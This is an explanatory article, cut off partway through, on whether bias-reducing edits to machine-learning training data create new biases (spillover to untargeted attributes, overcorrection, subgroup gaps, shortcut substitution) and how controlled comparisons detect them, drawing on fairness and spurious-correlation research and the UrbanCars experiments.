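# Do bias-reducing edits to training data create new biases, and how is that checked?

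## What counts as a bias, a data edit and a new bias

Machine-learning models learn from examples, such as labelled photographs, records of past decisions and text from the web. They tend to pick up any regularities in these examples, including ones their developers don't want. One remedy is a data edit, which is a deliberate change to training data, or to the instructions that produce it, made to reduce a bias.

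Developers and researchers tend to test a treated model only for the bias they set out to treat, so they often don't ask whether such an edit also creates new biases. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, make this criticism of work on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, found the same habit in research on software that makes decisions about people. They applied 11 methods for making such software fairer on one attribute, such as sex, and then measured its fairness on an attribute the methods had not targeted, such as race. Fairness on the untargeted attribute fell in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. Only some of the 11 methods change training data, so these figures are not a rate for data edits, but they are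 reason enough to check data edits for new biases.

### Two senses of "bias"

*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 24027, which defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This definition is broad enough to include differences nobody objects to. For example, a program that separates likely reoffenders from other offenders has to treat the two groups differently. Two narrower senses of bias matter for data edits.

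One kind of bias is a statistical shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of the task. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the model can score well by using the background instead of the bird. It is then likely to misclassify a landbird photographed beside a lake. Some shortcuts, like this one, also hold outside the dataset, while others come from how someone collected the data, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature.

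In its other, social sense, bias is unequal treatment of groups of people. A common measure is a gap in rates. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, subtract the share of the disadvantaged group that gets a good outcome from the share of the favoured group that does. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women are accepted, a gap of 40 percentage points.

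The two senses overlap when the shortcut relies on membership in a social group. Race or gender may well help a credit-scoring model predict past decisions, but neither is a legitimate basis for scoring credit. According to the survey, the technical differences between the two problems are small, so methods built for one can often treat the other. The overlap is only partial, because a shortcut that makes a model misclassify a pheasant discriminates against no one, and a model can serve a group badly without a shortcut, simply because its training data had too few examples of that group.

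Imbalanced data does not necessarily make a model biased. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) survey the many meanings of "bias" and conclude that bias in building a model may or may not lead to bias in the result, and that its influence is sometimes good.

### Kinds of data edit

Filtering removes items from a training set, usually with a word list or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). For example, a developer might delete every web page that contains an ethnic slur. Developers also filter data for reasons other than reducing bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes removing violent and sexual pictures.

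Reweighting keeps every item and makes some count for more or less. Kamiran and Calders calculate a weight for each combination of sex and outcome by dividing the share of the data it would have if sex and outcome were unrelated by the share it actually has. In their example, half of the ten applicants are women and six of the ten are accepted, so accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data if the two were unrelated. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Accepted men get 0.75, rejected women 0.67 and rejected men 2. With these weights, the acceptance rate is the same for women and men.

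Relabelling changes the recorded answers instead. Kamiran and Calders rank the applicants by their predicted chance of acceptance. They then switch the highest-ranked rejected woman to "accepted" and the lowest-ranked accepted man to "rejected", which closes the 40-point gap.

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training items with one feature changed. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) set out the method for text, using a dictionary of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". If the original text contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen", the augmented text also contains "the man cleaned the kitchen".

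Rewriting instructions comes a step earlier, since it changes the directions that people or models follow when they write the data. If most of the sample questions in those directions begin with "How many", an author might replace some of them with other kinds of question. *LINGO* (Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for making such revisions to reduce instruction bias, which is a pattern in the instructions that writers copy into the data.

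A developer can also add preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and train the model to favour the better one. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, did this to reduce gender bias. One of their prompts describes parents choosing between two preschools, one with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is a good preschool teacher. The story gives no basis for choosing, so "Not answerable" is the better answer and "The female teacher" is the worse one.

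### Four outcomes that get called a "new bias"

People use the phrase "new bias" for at least four different things, and a test that catches one of them can easily miss another.

*An existing bias on an untargeted attribute grows.* Before any edit, five of the six natives among the ten applicants are accepted, against one of the four non-natives, a gap of 58 points. Relabelling changes a native woman's label to "accepted" and a non-native man's to "rejected". All six natives and none of the non-natives are then accepted, so the edit that closed the gap between the sexes has widened the ethnic gap to 100 points. Reweighting also widens the ethnic gap, but only to about 70 points. A textbook illustration with ten applicants can't show how often this happens, but it does show that it can happen when both methods work exactly as their designers intended. A change in bias on an untargeted attribute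 is called bias spillover, whether the bias grows or shrinks.

*An edit can create a new imbalance.* Counterfactual augmentation copies a whole body of text, so almost every word ends up with an even count and words that occur exactly once disappear, which doesn't happen in natural text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point this out in *It's All in the Name* and think the effect on a model is hard to predict. They prefer to avoid it by swapping the gendered words in a randomly chosen half of the documents, without making copies.

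*Overcorrection reverses the bias.* Kamiran and Calders note that their method causes slight discrimination in the other direction, because they round up when their formula calls for a fractional number of label changes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found a possible larger reversal in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. They measured how much more strongly mathematics than art was associated with male words, with zero meaning no difference. The score was 1.32 in embeddings built from untreated news text and −0.49 after augmentation that also swapped first names. The reversed association is too weak to distinguish from chance, so this result is a warning sign rather than a clear case of overcorrection.

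*The bias moves to a subgroup, or to a form that the test does not measure.* Chen and colleagues give an example in which 50% of white men, 40% of non-white men, 30% of white women and 20% of non-white women receive favourable outcomes. If the four groups are equally large, the gap is 20 points by sex and 10 by race, but 30 between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups. Pooling different kinds of questions can also hide a bias. After the gender training by Paraschou and colleagues, accuracy across all questions rose on every attribute in all three models they tested. On the ambiguous questions alone, where the right answer is that nobody can know, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three.

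To show that an edit has moved a bias into a hidden form, someone has to measure the hidden form before the edit as well as after it, because the hidden bias may have been there all along. For example, "football" and "business" can remain associated through their shared link to men even after an edit has weakened the link between "business" and "man". Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that the original form of counterfactual augmentation leaves such indirect bias in place, which is a failure to remove an old bias.

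### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 biographies, 600 of men (300 older, 300 younger) and 400 of women (100 older, 300 younger), and wants equal numbers of men and women. Deleting 200 men achieves that, but the mix of ages left in the data depends heavily on which men are deleted.

| Invented data | Older men | Younger men | Older women | Younger women | Older share of all | Older share of men | Older share of women |
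|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 200 men deleted at random | 200 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 37.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 200 older men deleted | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 80 older and 120 younger men deleted | 220 | 180 | 100 | 300 | 40% | 55% | 25% |

All three edits pass a check on gender alone. Random deletion lowers the share of older people slightly, from 40% to 37.5%, because the men in this collection are older on the whole than the women. Any method that balances the sexes and keeps the age mix within each sex will produce the same shift, because the new share is the average of 50% for men and 25% for women. For example, giving each woman's biography a weight of 1.5 and deleting nothing also produces 37.5%.

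A filter might instead happen to delete only older men, perhaps because it uses a list of words that are more common in accounts of long careers. The older share of the collection would then drop to 25%, and a developer who checks only gender wouldn't notice.

But the same filter also removed the link between age and gender, since men and women now have the same age mix. Someone worried about the visibility of older people would call the result a new bias, while someone worried about the link between age and gender would call it an improvement. The edit in the bottom row does the reverse, keeping the older share at 40% but widening the age gap between men and women from 25 points to 30. A claim that an edit created a new bias is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

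### The unedited twin

Counting biographies shows how the edit changed the data, but its effect on a model is harder to establish. Suppose a model trained on the filtered biographies rarely writes about older people. The filter may be the cause, but most of the people in the original collection were also young, so a model trained on that collection might have behaved similarly. Comparing the edited model with last year's release or a competitor's model does not help much, because those models differ from it in many other ways.

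Checking whether an edit created a bias requires a second model, trained in the same way on the unedited data. Since the edit is the only deliberate difference between the two models, a difference in behaviour that is larger than chance can be attributed to it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues made this comparison by also testing embeddings built from the untreated text. One of their tests on Wikipedia text measured how strongly science is associated with men and the arts with women. The untreated embeddings scored 1.51, and those built using the simplest form of augmentation scored 1.66, so the edit may have made the bias worse. Without the untreated score, 1.66 would look like bias that the edit had failed to remove.

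A difference that small could still be luck, because training involves random choices and two runs on identical data will not give identical models. The solution is to repeat the experiment. Chen and colleagues ran each of theirs 20 times, with a new random division of the data each time. A filtered training set is also smaller than the original, which can make the comparison misleading, so a careful developer would also train a comparison model on data with the same number of items removed at random.

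Testing one model before and after extra training can't, on its own, show why its scores changed. Paraschou and colleagues tested their models this way, and the average accuracy of one of them, Mistral 7B, rose by 14.5%. But Mistral had often failed to answer in the required format before the training, and it failed less often afterwards. Some of the gain may therefore reflect practice with multiple-choice questions rather than fairer answers, and Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. Training a second copy of the model on the same number of pairs, in the same format but on subjects unrelated to gender, would help to separate them.

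Studies of post-hoc interventions, which change a finished model or its prompt but not its training data, give only indirect evidence about data edits. Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments of this kind on ten language models, using four techniques. Two subtract from the model's internal activity a direction that represents an attribute such as gender, one adjusts some of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), and one adds an instruction to the prompt. The overall score on untargeted attributes worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements. Each model was compared with itself without the intervention, so the difference can be attributed to the intervention. But subtracting a direction disturbs associations that the model has already formed, whereas a model trained from the start on edited data forms different ones. The score also combines freedom from stereotypes with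 the ability to tell a sensible sentence from an irrelevant one, so a model can score worse by becoming less coherent without becoming more prejudiced. These results make it plausible that attributes are entangled inside language models, which is a reason to test whether data edits also affect untargeted attributes, but they cannot be used to estimate the size or direction of that effect.

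## Theory: why removing one pattern can strengthen another

A model that has learned several shortcuts combines the evidence from all of them. On some inputs, one shortcut cancels a mistake that another would cause, so removing the first shortcut leads the model to make that mistake.

### Two shortcuts and a true feature

Suppose a model must choose between two answers using three clues. The true feature, the part of the input the task is about, points to the right answer 80% of the time. Shortcuts A and B each point to it 95% of the time. If the clues err independently, the best way to combine them is to add their log odds. The true feature then has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39 (odds of 4 to 1), and each shortcut has a weight of ln 19 = 2.94 (odds of 19 to 1). A clue's weight is added when it points to the right answer and subtracted when it points to the wrong one, so the model is right whenever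 the sum is above zero.

Take an input on which the true feature and A point to the right answer and B points to the wrong one. A and B cancel, which leaves +1.39, and the model is right. Now a developer edits the training data so that A no longer predicts anything, and a new model learns to give A no weight. The sum drops to −1.56 and the answer is wrong. The table gives the sums for all four groups of inputs, assuming that the true feature points to the right answer. (The sums use unrounded weights.)

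| Group | No edit | A removed | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both agree with the true feature | +7.28, right | +4.33, right | +1.39, right |
| A agrees, B conflicts | +1.39, right | −1.56, wrong | +1.39, right |
| A conflicts, B agrees | +1.39, right | +4.33, right | +1.39, right |
| A and B both conflict | −4.50, wrong | −1.56, wrong | +1.39, right |

Removing shortcut A makes the model wrong on one group it had right and corrects none of the groups it had wrong. Removing both A and B makes it right on every group. B's weight stays at 2.94 when A is removed. Its influence grows only because nothing that remains can outweigh it, so the model's answer follows B on every input.

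Average accuracy depends on which data the developer uses to measure it. On new data that resemble the training data, the model is right about 98% of the time before the edit, 95% after the developer removes A and 80% after the developer removes both shortcuts. On data where each shortcut agrees with the right answer only half the time, the figures are 65%, 50% and 80%. On this second kind of data, removing only one shortcut makes the model less accurate than it was before the edit, while removing both makes it more accurate.

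### The general rule

Alavi (2026) works out the general case in *Peel, Don't Whack*. In the model, the right answer is +1 or −1, and an input consists of one core feature (the true feature) and any number of shortcuts. Each feature is a number of fixed size whose sign matches the right answer with a set probability, independently of the other features. An edit replaces a shortcut's sign with the result of a coin toss and leaves everything else alone, like pasting a random background behind a bird. Alavi calls a shortcut edited this way "covered".

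Logistic regression is a standard method that weights features and adds them up. Given unlimited edited data, it assigns a covered shortcut a weight of zero. Every other feature contributes its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that it matches the right answer. Alavi calls this contribution the feature's salience. For any group of inputs on which the core feature is correct, the sum is then:

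core salience + saliences of the uncovered shortcuts that agree − saliences of the uncovered shortcuts that conflict

The model is right exactly when this sum, the margin, is above zero. Using 0.8 for the core feature and 0.95 for each shortcut reproduces every number in the table, so the worked example is a special case of Alavi's model.

The same rule holds in a second setting, where the core feature and all the uncovered shortcuts are right on every training example. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most neural networks, approaches the solution that separates the two classes by the widest gap. A feature's salience here is the square of its size and does not depend on its reliability. If the core feature has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have 0.8 each, the shortcuts together outweigh it, even though the core feature alone would classify every training example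 correctly.

The rule implies that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, but can lower accuracy on an individual group. The worst group is always the one in which every uncovered shortcut conflicts with the core feature. Its margin is the core salience minus the saliences of all the uncovered shortcuts, so covering another shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms. But in a group where the newly covered shortcut agreed with the core feature, the margin shrinks by that shortcut's salience. The model goes from right to wrong on that group if the margin was positive but no larger than the salience. In the worked example, the margin was 1.39 and the salience of A was 2.94, so this condition holds. This gives an explanation for what Li and colleagues called the Whac-a-Mole effect after experiments with image classifiers.

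The guarantee about the worst group does not ensure that accuracy on that group improves. In the worked example, removing A raises the lowest margin from −4.50 to −1.56, but the model still misclassifies every example in that group, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero. A developer who tracks only worst-group accuracy would see no change while the model fails on a second group.

But a developer does not need to find every shortcut, because the model handles all groups correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the remaining shortcuts. In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Covering only the strongest shortcut makes the model fail on two groups it had handled correctly. Covering the two strongest makes it correct on every group, because the remaining shortcut has a salience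 of 0.41, compared with 1.39 for the core feature.

### How many bad edits the method tolerates

Developers increasingly use one AI model to make such edits and another to check them, and the checker sometimes accepts a bad edit. For example, an editing model told to change the background might also turn a landbird into a waterbird, while the label still reads "landbird". Each of these errors teaches the model trained on the edited data that the core feature, here the bird itself, is less reliable than it is.

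For logistic regression with equally common answers, Alavi derives the highest share of false accepts at which every group still comes out right:

tolerance = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

Here p is the reliability of the core feature, and q is the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts, converted back into a probability. With both shortcuts covered in the worked example, q is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.3 / 0.6, or half of all accepted edits. With only A covered, q is 0.95 and the tolerance is negative, so the method fails even with a perfect checker. In the example with three shortcuts, covering the two strongest leaves q at 0.6 and a tolerance of one third. When a third of accepted edits are bad, the apparent reliability of the core feature falls from 80% to 60%, equal to that of the remaining shortcut.

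In the setting with error-free training data, there may be no tolerance for false accepts. Even a single false accept has a core feature that contradicts its label, while the uncovered shortcuts still match it. Under a mild condition on the other examples, ignoring the core feature completely then gives the widest gap. In one of Alavi's simulations, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restores some tolerance, and so does adding a single genuine example in which an uncovered shortcut conflicts with the label.

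### Does the rule hold outside the equations?

When Alavi simulated a developer editing every training example, a group got worse in 98.4% of the cases where the rule predicted it would. When the developer edited only half of the examples, covered shortcuts kept some of their weight and only 35% of the predicted declines appeared.

Alavi also trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs after adding four artificial shortcuts to the pictures: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points where the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the right answer and another still conflicted with it. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy from 0 to 70.9%. The theory predicted no change for groups in which all the conflicting shortcuts were already covered, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, apparently because helpful shortcuts had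 let the network classify pictures correctly even when it could not recognise the animal. The harm from false accepts also grew gradually, without the sharp threshold in the formula.

A test with more realistic pictures used birds on land or water backgrounds, some of them with a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. These declines were much smaller than the collapse in the worked example because the network could recognise the birds well. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered. The tolerance for bad edits was lower than Alavi had predicted. Alavi's formula assumes that all answers are equally common,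 but one class made up only 21% of these pictures. A correction that Alavi derived after seeing the failure reduces the predicted tolerance under full coverage from 50% to 21%, which fits the results.

### When removal changes the remaining weights

In Alavi's logistic model the remaining weights stay the same, but *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) describes a mechanism that makes them grow. It arises when a model has more features than training examples, so many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training methods tend to choose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the prediction over all the available features.

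Their smallest example has a single training example with a target value of 2. One true feature and two spurious features, which act as shortcuts, each have the value 1. The smallest set of weights that adds up to 2 is two-thirds on each feature. If one spurious feature is removed, the smallest set becomes 1 on each remaining feature, so the model relies more on the other spurious feature. This happens because the two spurious features overlap in the training data and can substitute for each other.

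The extra weight makes predictions worse wherever the remaining spurious feature is misleading. In the same example, that feature also depends on a second true feature, which is zero in the only training data point. Through the spurious feature, the model effectively weights the second true feature at −2 before the removal and −3 after it, when the correct weight is +2. The edit therefore worsens predictions for groups whose members differ a lot on the second true feature.

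Removing the only spurious feature can also hurt, because such a feature sometimes carries useful information about features the training data don't show. In another of their examples, a model with a spurious feature gives one unseen true feature exactly the right weight of 2, but gives a second a weight of −2 when it should also be 2. Removing the spurious feature makes both weights zero, so predictions become less accurate for people who vary on the first unseen feature and more accurate for people who vary on the second.

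Khani and Liang found similar trade-offs in real data. They trained a network on photographs of celebrities to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with and without information about earrings. Removing the earring information lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but the groups moved in opposite directions:

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earring information | Accuracy without it |
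|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from about 62 points to 26, but accuracy fell for two groups that made up two-thirds of the photographs. In a comparison closer to the overlap mechanism, Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that also used earrings, and accuracy on the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

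They also removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", from online comments before training a model to detect toxic ones. The largest gap in accuracy between terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for harmless ones. But the model became more likely to miss abuse containing the word "gay", as its accuracy on those comments fell by 40 points. Its accuracy on harmless comments containing the word rose by 19 points, so it was less likely to flag people for mentioning that they are gay.

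These models had only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples. When Khani and Liang added training data in a test with handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank. The mechanism should therefore matter most where examples are scarce, which may include rare groups in a large dataset.

### The limits of balancing

Developers can balance the data by adding, removing or reweighting examples until a pattern occurs equally often with every answer, but this does not guarantee that they avoid these problems. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any set of feature values and answers, including balanced ones, there is one test set on which removing a spurious feature lowers the error and another on which removing it raises the error. Whether removal helps also depends on all the other features.

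Balancing works in some conditions. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to tell low digits from high ones in images where the colour of a strip of noise usually indicated the answer. Balancing colour against the answer raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. In a variant, a green cross in one corner also went with the answer, but they balanced only the colour. Worst-group accuracy was then 56%, against 65% overall. Because that variant had no unedited version for comparison, the result shows that the repair was incomplete, not that balancing did new harm. *When More is Less* (2023) also reports mixed results, for medical data from two hospitals. Balancing how common a disease was in each hospital's data often improved worst-group performance, but not always, partly because discarding records to achieve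 balance leaves less data to train on.

The problem is harder in text, where nearly every word is a possible shortcut. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal anything about the answer. They call a task that meets this strict standard a "competency problem", meaning that every answer is equally likely given any one word. A film review containing "amazing" is probably positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and reads the rest.

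Gardner and colleagues show why real datasets don't meet this standard. A writer might draw reviews from a perfectly balanced pool but, with probability r, reject any negative review that contains "amazing" and draw again. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" is then 1 / (2 − r), which is 50% when the writer has no bias (r = 0) and 67% when r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce this share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect and, in their view, easier for a model to exploit.

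They then ask when small edits to existing examples remove such a pattern, and conclude that, in practice, if editors choose what to change independently of the words present, the edits to examples with a given word should change the right answer about half the time. Suppose 80% of the reviews with "amazing" are positive and editors leave that word in place while changing others. If every edit reverses the verdict, 80% of the edited reviews with "amazing" are negative, so the original bias is reversed. If half the edits reverse it, 50% are negative. Keeping the originals alongside the fully reversed copies would also balance this word. Two existing sets of edits fit the theory. In a collection of yes-or-no questions, where a typical word's edits changed the answer 43% of the time, most of the word patterns disappeared. In a set of film reviews, where every edit changed the answer, the patterns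 looked much the same as before.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that human editors do not choose their changes independently of the words in front of them. They point out that when this independence assumption fails, it is easy to construct an editing procedure that introduces bias into a dataset that had none. This is a theoretical claim about what edits can do, not about what editors usually do.

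Even perfect balance on single words leaves patterns in pairs of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with four tiny reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each verdict, so no single word predicts the verdict. But a model can memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require adding a negative "very good" and a positive "not good", which would leave nothing for a model to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information in the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful intermediate level of balancing exists.

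Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found that balancing single words can make word pairs more predictive of the answer. They reweighted collections of sentence pairs and question pairs so that thousands of individual words became less predictive. The reweighting worked on three of four datasets. The gap measures how strongly words or word pairs are associated with the answer. It is the average difference, in percentage points, between the mix of answers among items with a given word or word pair and the mix expected if there were no association.

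| Dataset | Single-word gap before | Single-word gap after | Word-pair gap before | Word-pair gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

A likely reason is that reweighting gives a few exceptions much of the weight. In SNLI, "nobody" appears in 2,368 pairs of sentences that contradict each other and in only 13 others. To balance the three possible answers, those 13 would need two-thirds of the weight of all the pairs containing "nobody", and every other phrase in them would gain weight too. Serrano and colleagues found a new imbalance in the word pairs in the data but did not test whether models used it. They did find that models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data still favoured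 the answers that went with particular words in the original data.

### Which patterns should a developer remove?

In reply to the strict standard of Gardner and colleagues, Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that words can correlate with answers for different reasons. Suppose reviewers who mention pizza are usually happy. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a positive verdict. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the verdict unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the association with "pizza" is a harmful shortcut, and it would fail among reviewers who dislike pizza. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that all words are uninformative only when topics and negations are exactly balanced, which will almost never happen in natural text. Word counts alone cannot identify the harmful patterns, so someone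 has to supply knowledge of the task.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes between words that are irrelevant to the answer and words, such as "not", that affect the answer but do not determine it alone. A developer can safely make a model ignore the irrelevant words, but making it ignore "not" would damage its ability to do the task. Alavi proves a related limit for data of any kind. If two features both predict the answer, the dataset is compatible with either being the core feature, and any model that does well on cases where the features conflict under one interpretation does badly under the other.

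Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend some of these associations as common sense. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that has unlearned this will do worse when a text gives no other clue. They make an exception for social biases, such as links between professions and gender, where there is good reason to stop a model from using the usual association. But they expect balancing to be only a partial remedy there too.

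### Fair by gender and by race, but not by both

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example of a bias that moves to a subgroup. There are four subgroups of equal size, and a program accepts every black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
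| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An edit to training data can close both the gender gap and the race gap while increasing the number of subgroups that are never accepted. Suppose the original records cover four equal-sized groups, with acceptance rates of 100% for white men, 50% for white women, 50% for black men and 0% for black women. The gender gap and the race gap are both 50 points. Relabelling the records so that only white women and black men are accepted, at equal rates, closes both gaps, but now white men as well as black women are never accepted. Setting all four rates to 50% would also close both gaps. A target that covers only gender and race separately does not distinguish between these two edits.

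The number of subgroups to check grows quickly with the number of attributes, and 18 yes-or-no attributes can already be combined in 262,144 ways. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can be guaranteed to find the worst-treated subgroup in every case. They also show that ordinary learning algorithms can search for such subgroups well enough to be useful on real data. Fairness on separate attributes does not always hide a large subgroup gap. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, identify conditions under which a developer can calculate subgroup fairness exactly from the separate attributes, and they derive limits on how bad it can be in other cases. Still, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up in which common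 fairness methods, including reweighting, often passed the tests on separate attributes but left substantial subgroup gaps.

### From possible harm to actual harm

In the additive model, an edit can cause new harm only if the shortcut it targets had been offsetting an untreated one and the true feature is too weak to outweigh what remains. In Khani and Liang's model, the shortcuts must overlap and there must be too few examples to determine the weights.

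How often an edit does harm depends on the data. In the two-shortcut example, removing A turns right answers into wrong ones on 3.8% of inputs if they resemble the training data, and on 20% if the shortcuts no longer predict the answer. To estimate the harm for a real model, a developer would need to know every shortcut it uses, how strong each one is and how often they conflict in practice, and nobody has such a list for a large collection of text or images. The mathematics also describes much simpler systems than the ones people use. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a shortcut comes to dominate a small two-layer network when it is as strongly tied to the answer as possible. The task in that proof has the same structure as the four tiny reviews, and according to the paper, how nonlinear networks learn shortcuts is not understood even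 for tasks this basic.

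## Experiments with known shortcuts

Researchers can test the theory by training models on data whose shortcuts they know. They plant several shortcuts in a dataset or identify existing ones, apply a fix for one, and measure whether the model relies on the others more than a model trained without the fix does.

### Cars, backgrounds and fire hydrants

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiments that gave the Whac-a-Mole effect its name. The researchers built a dataset, UrbanCars, by pasting a car in the centre of a background scene and a second object to the right of the car. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest and field roads, and country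 objects include cows, horses and sheep.

The training set has 8,000 pictures. The background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 pictures. Li and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on pictures mixed in these proportions, then measured its reliance on a shortcut by how far accuracy dropped when only that shortcut was misleading.

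The comparison covers 14 existing methods, only some of which edit data. One deletes pictures until every combination of car type and labelled shortcut is equally common. Another adds copies in which a grey box hides the car or random noise replaces everything around it. A third, Just Train Twice, is a form of reweighting that counts each of an early model's mistakes 100 times when training the final model. Others change only the training procedure. Group DRO, for example, concentrates training on the groups with the largest errors. All the models in the table are versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the 2010s. A negative drop in the table means that accuracy rose.

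| Treatment | What it changes | Usual accuracy | Drop, background misleading | Drop, object misleading | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Deletion to balance backgrounds | Data | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Deletion to balance objects | Data | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Deletion to balance both | Data | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Added grey-box and noise copies | Data | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
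| Just Train Twice, early model trained for one pass | Data | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, early model trained for two passes | Data | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO with background labels | Training | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | Training | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | Both | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Deleting training pictures to balance the backgrounds removed the model's dependence on them, but more than tripled the accuracy lost when the object was misleading. Accuracy on pictures where only the object was misleading fell from about 86% to 56%. Balancing the objects caused an even larger fall on pictures where only the background was misleading, from about 82% to 33%, which is worse than guessing.

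Some of this harm may come from having less data. Only 200 pictures of each type of car have a misleading background, so balancing the backgrounds leaves about 800 of the 8,000 pictures. Balancing both shortcuts leaves about 80, which probably explains why usual accuracy then falls to 71.1%. The comparison does not include a model trained on 800 pictures chosen at random. But lost data can't be the whole explanation, because Group DRO keeps every picture and also made the model rely more on the unlabelled shortcut. The other two methods that use shortcut labels had the same effect, whichever shortcut the labels covered.

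The added copies are a much weaker example. Li and colleagues count them as amplifying the background shortcut, but the drop when only the background was misleading rose just from 15.3 to 16.0 points. Most developers would accept that increase because the drop when both shortcuts were misleading shrank from 69.2 to 19.4 points.

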